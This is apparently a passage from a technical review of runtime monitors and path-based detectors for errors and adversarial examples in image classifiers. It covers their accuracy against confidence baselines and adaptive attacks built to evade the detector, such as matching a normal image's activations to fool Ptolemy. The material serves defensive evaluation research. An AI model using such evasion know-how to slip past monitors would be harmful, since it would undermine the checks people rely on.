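Errors clearly have unusual patterns more often than correct predictions do. But even at its strictest setting, the monitor misses almost a third of errors, and eight out of nine alarms are false. With γ = 2, it misses 100 of the 119 errors. Cheng and colleagues present this setting as useful because the monitor rarely raises an alarm and about a third of its alarms are correct.

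They also tested a monitor for stop signs on a network that recognises 43 kinds of traffic sign. At γ = 3, it flagged 4.58% of images, and 54.54% of those were misclassified. These percentages match a test of only 240 images, with 11 flagged and 6 of those misclassified, although the result looks much better than the one for digits. At γ = 0, the same calculation gives 79 flagged images, 8 of them misclassified. Relaxing the monitor to γ = 3 therefore cut false alarms from 71 to 5 and missed only two more errors, but with so few cases another test could easily give a different result.

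*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that methods of this kind give little guidance on which layer to monitor or how to treat familiar images that the network misclassifies. One variant it describes picks neurons that are always positive or always negative for a class, and sets bounds that exclude the values seen when the network misclassifies training images. It raises an alarm when too many neurons cross their bounds.

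### The comparison with output confidence

Cheng and colleagues don't compare their monitor with the network's own confidence. They could have flagged the 766 digits with the lowest top-class probability and checked whether these included more than 82 errors. The studies of path detectors don't appear to report such a comparison for ordinary mistakes either.

Other internal scores have not reliably beaten that baseline. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared methods on ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and new classes. None beat the top-class probability across this range. Several did better on images from very different sources, but not on the subtler changes that are more likely in deployment.

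The methods did not include a path detector, but one of them also examines activations. It measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training classes, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the values vary together. In a vision transformer, this score was worse than the top-class probability on all six sets of ordinary test images. It did better mainly on images of new classes. ADCP's success with out-of-distribution images therefore does not guarantee that it would find ordinary mistakes.

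Jaeger and colleagues object to judging detectors only by whether they recognise unfamiliar images, because recognising those isn't the same as recognising errors. A detector that flags an unusual photograph of a bear hasn't prevented an error if the network classifies the photograph correctly. The network may also misclassify a normal photograph, and a detector that lets it pass still gets credit on the usual test.

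They recommend AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. It accepts images one at a time, from most to least confident, and averages the error rates among those accepted at each step. Suppose four predictions, in that order, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.146. If the wrong prediction ranked last, the average would fall to 0.063. Unlike the AUC, AURC also improves when the classifier makes fewer mistakes, so a detector can't look good just because its network makes many errors that are easy to detect.

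The top-class probability is a fairly strong baseline. For the convolutional networks in the study, it separated wrong from right predictions with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94 on ordinary test images. Rounding can make it look worse than it is, because many probabilities near 1 become exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, calculating the transformer's probabilities with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers raised the AUC from 0.86 to 0.95, so a path detector might outperform the 32-bit baseline only because of rounding.

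*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that the top-class probability detected errors on corrupted ImageNet photographs with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.85. Three methods that reshape the network's activations before computing a score all did worse. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, the top-class probability had an AUC of 0.55, and eight scores based on outputs or activations ranged from 0.41 to 0.57. A better detector would be most useful on photographs like these, but the network makes these mistakes confidently, and the images may follow the wrong class's path closely, which would make the errors hard for a path detector to catch.

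### Attackers who know the detector

Qiu and colleagues mention that other researchers had defeated an earlier detector, MagNet, by slightly enlarging the changes to the image. Neither Qiu's group nor Zhao's reported an adaptive attack on its own detector.

Gan and colleagues did test Ptolemy in this way, following a published checklist for evaluating defences. Their attacks altered an image so that its activations resembled those of a normal image from another class. Every attack changed the prediction, which is unsurprising because nothing limited how much the image could be altered. The mean squared distortion averaged 0.007 and never exceeded 0.035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average corresponds to a typical change of about 0.08 per pixel, more than twice the common limit of 8/255.

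Detection became less accurate as the attack matched more of AlexNet's eight layers. Attacks that matched only a few layers were easier to detect than ordinary ones, while stronger versions were harder. Gan and colleagues conclude that Ptolemy still defends effectively against these attacks. They also found no strong relation between detection and how similar the paths of the original and target classes were, so choosing a similar class didn't clearly help the attacker. This is reassuring because the 2018 results for tabby and tiger cats had suggested that it would.

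However, the test is weaker than it appears because it gave the attacker an unnecessarily difficult goal. Ptolemy checks which neurons are on the path, but the attacker tried to reproduce the activations themselves. Two images with quite different activations can have the same path, so an attacker who failed to match the activations might still have been able to match the path. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that matching activations is sufficient but not necessary. They tried a limited exhaustive search for images with a matching path, but it produced pictures that no longer looked like the originals. They left more intelligent searches to future work.

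They also report adaptive results for only one network and two of Ptolemy's variants. No independent group seems to have published an adaptive test of Ptolemy or of the effective-path detector, so the evidence that Ptolemy resists a well-informed attacker comes from this one experiment by its designers.

Standards have since become stricter. *GraphRectify* treats attacks that account for the detector as necessary in any evaluation, and its final test uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector together. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) separates the outcomes of such an attack. If 90% of attempts change the prediction and half of those pass the detector, the attack fools the whole system in 45% of attempts. This joint rate is what matters to a user, and an AUC for detection alone doesn't reveal it.

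The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* closely resembles path detectors because it looks for inconsistencies between layers. In a white-box test on a ResNet-110, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the detector used alone had a robust accuracy of only about 21% to 23% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The study also included an attack that doesn't use gradients, to check whether the detector was merely making gradients uninformative. This check would be especially relevant to Ptolemy, because its path extraction depends on rankings and cut-offs that have no useful gradient.

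*Learning to Verify* offers some evidence on whether class-specific patterns help against adaptive attacks. For each class, its method identifies activation patterns that distinguish real images from adversarial ones aimed at that class. During training, these patterns guide the creation of difficult adversarial images, which a second network learns to reject. This network withstood adaptive attacks substantially better than detectors based on confidence or internal features. But removing parts of the method showed that most of the improvement came from training against adaptive attacks, and that the class-specific patterns mainly helped accuracy on normal images.
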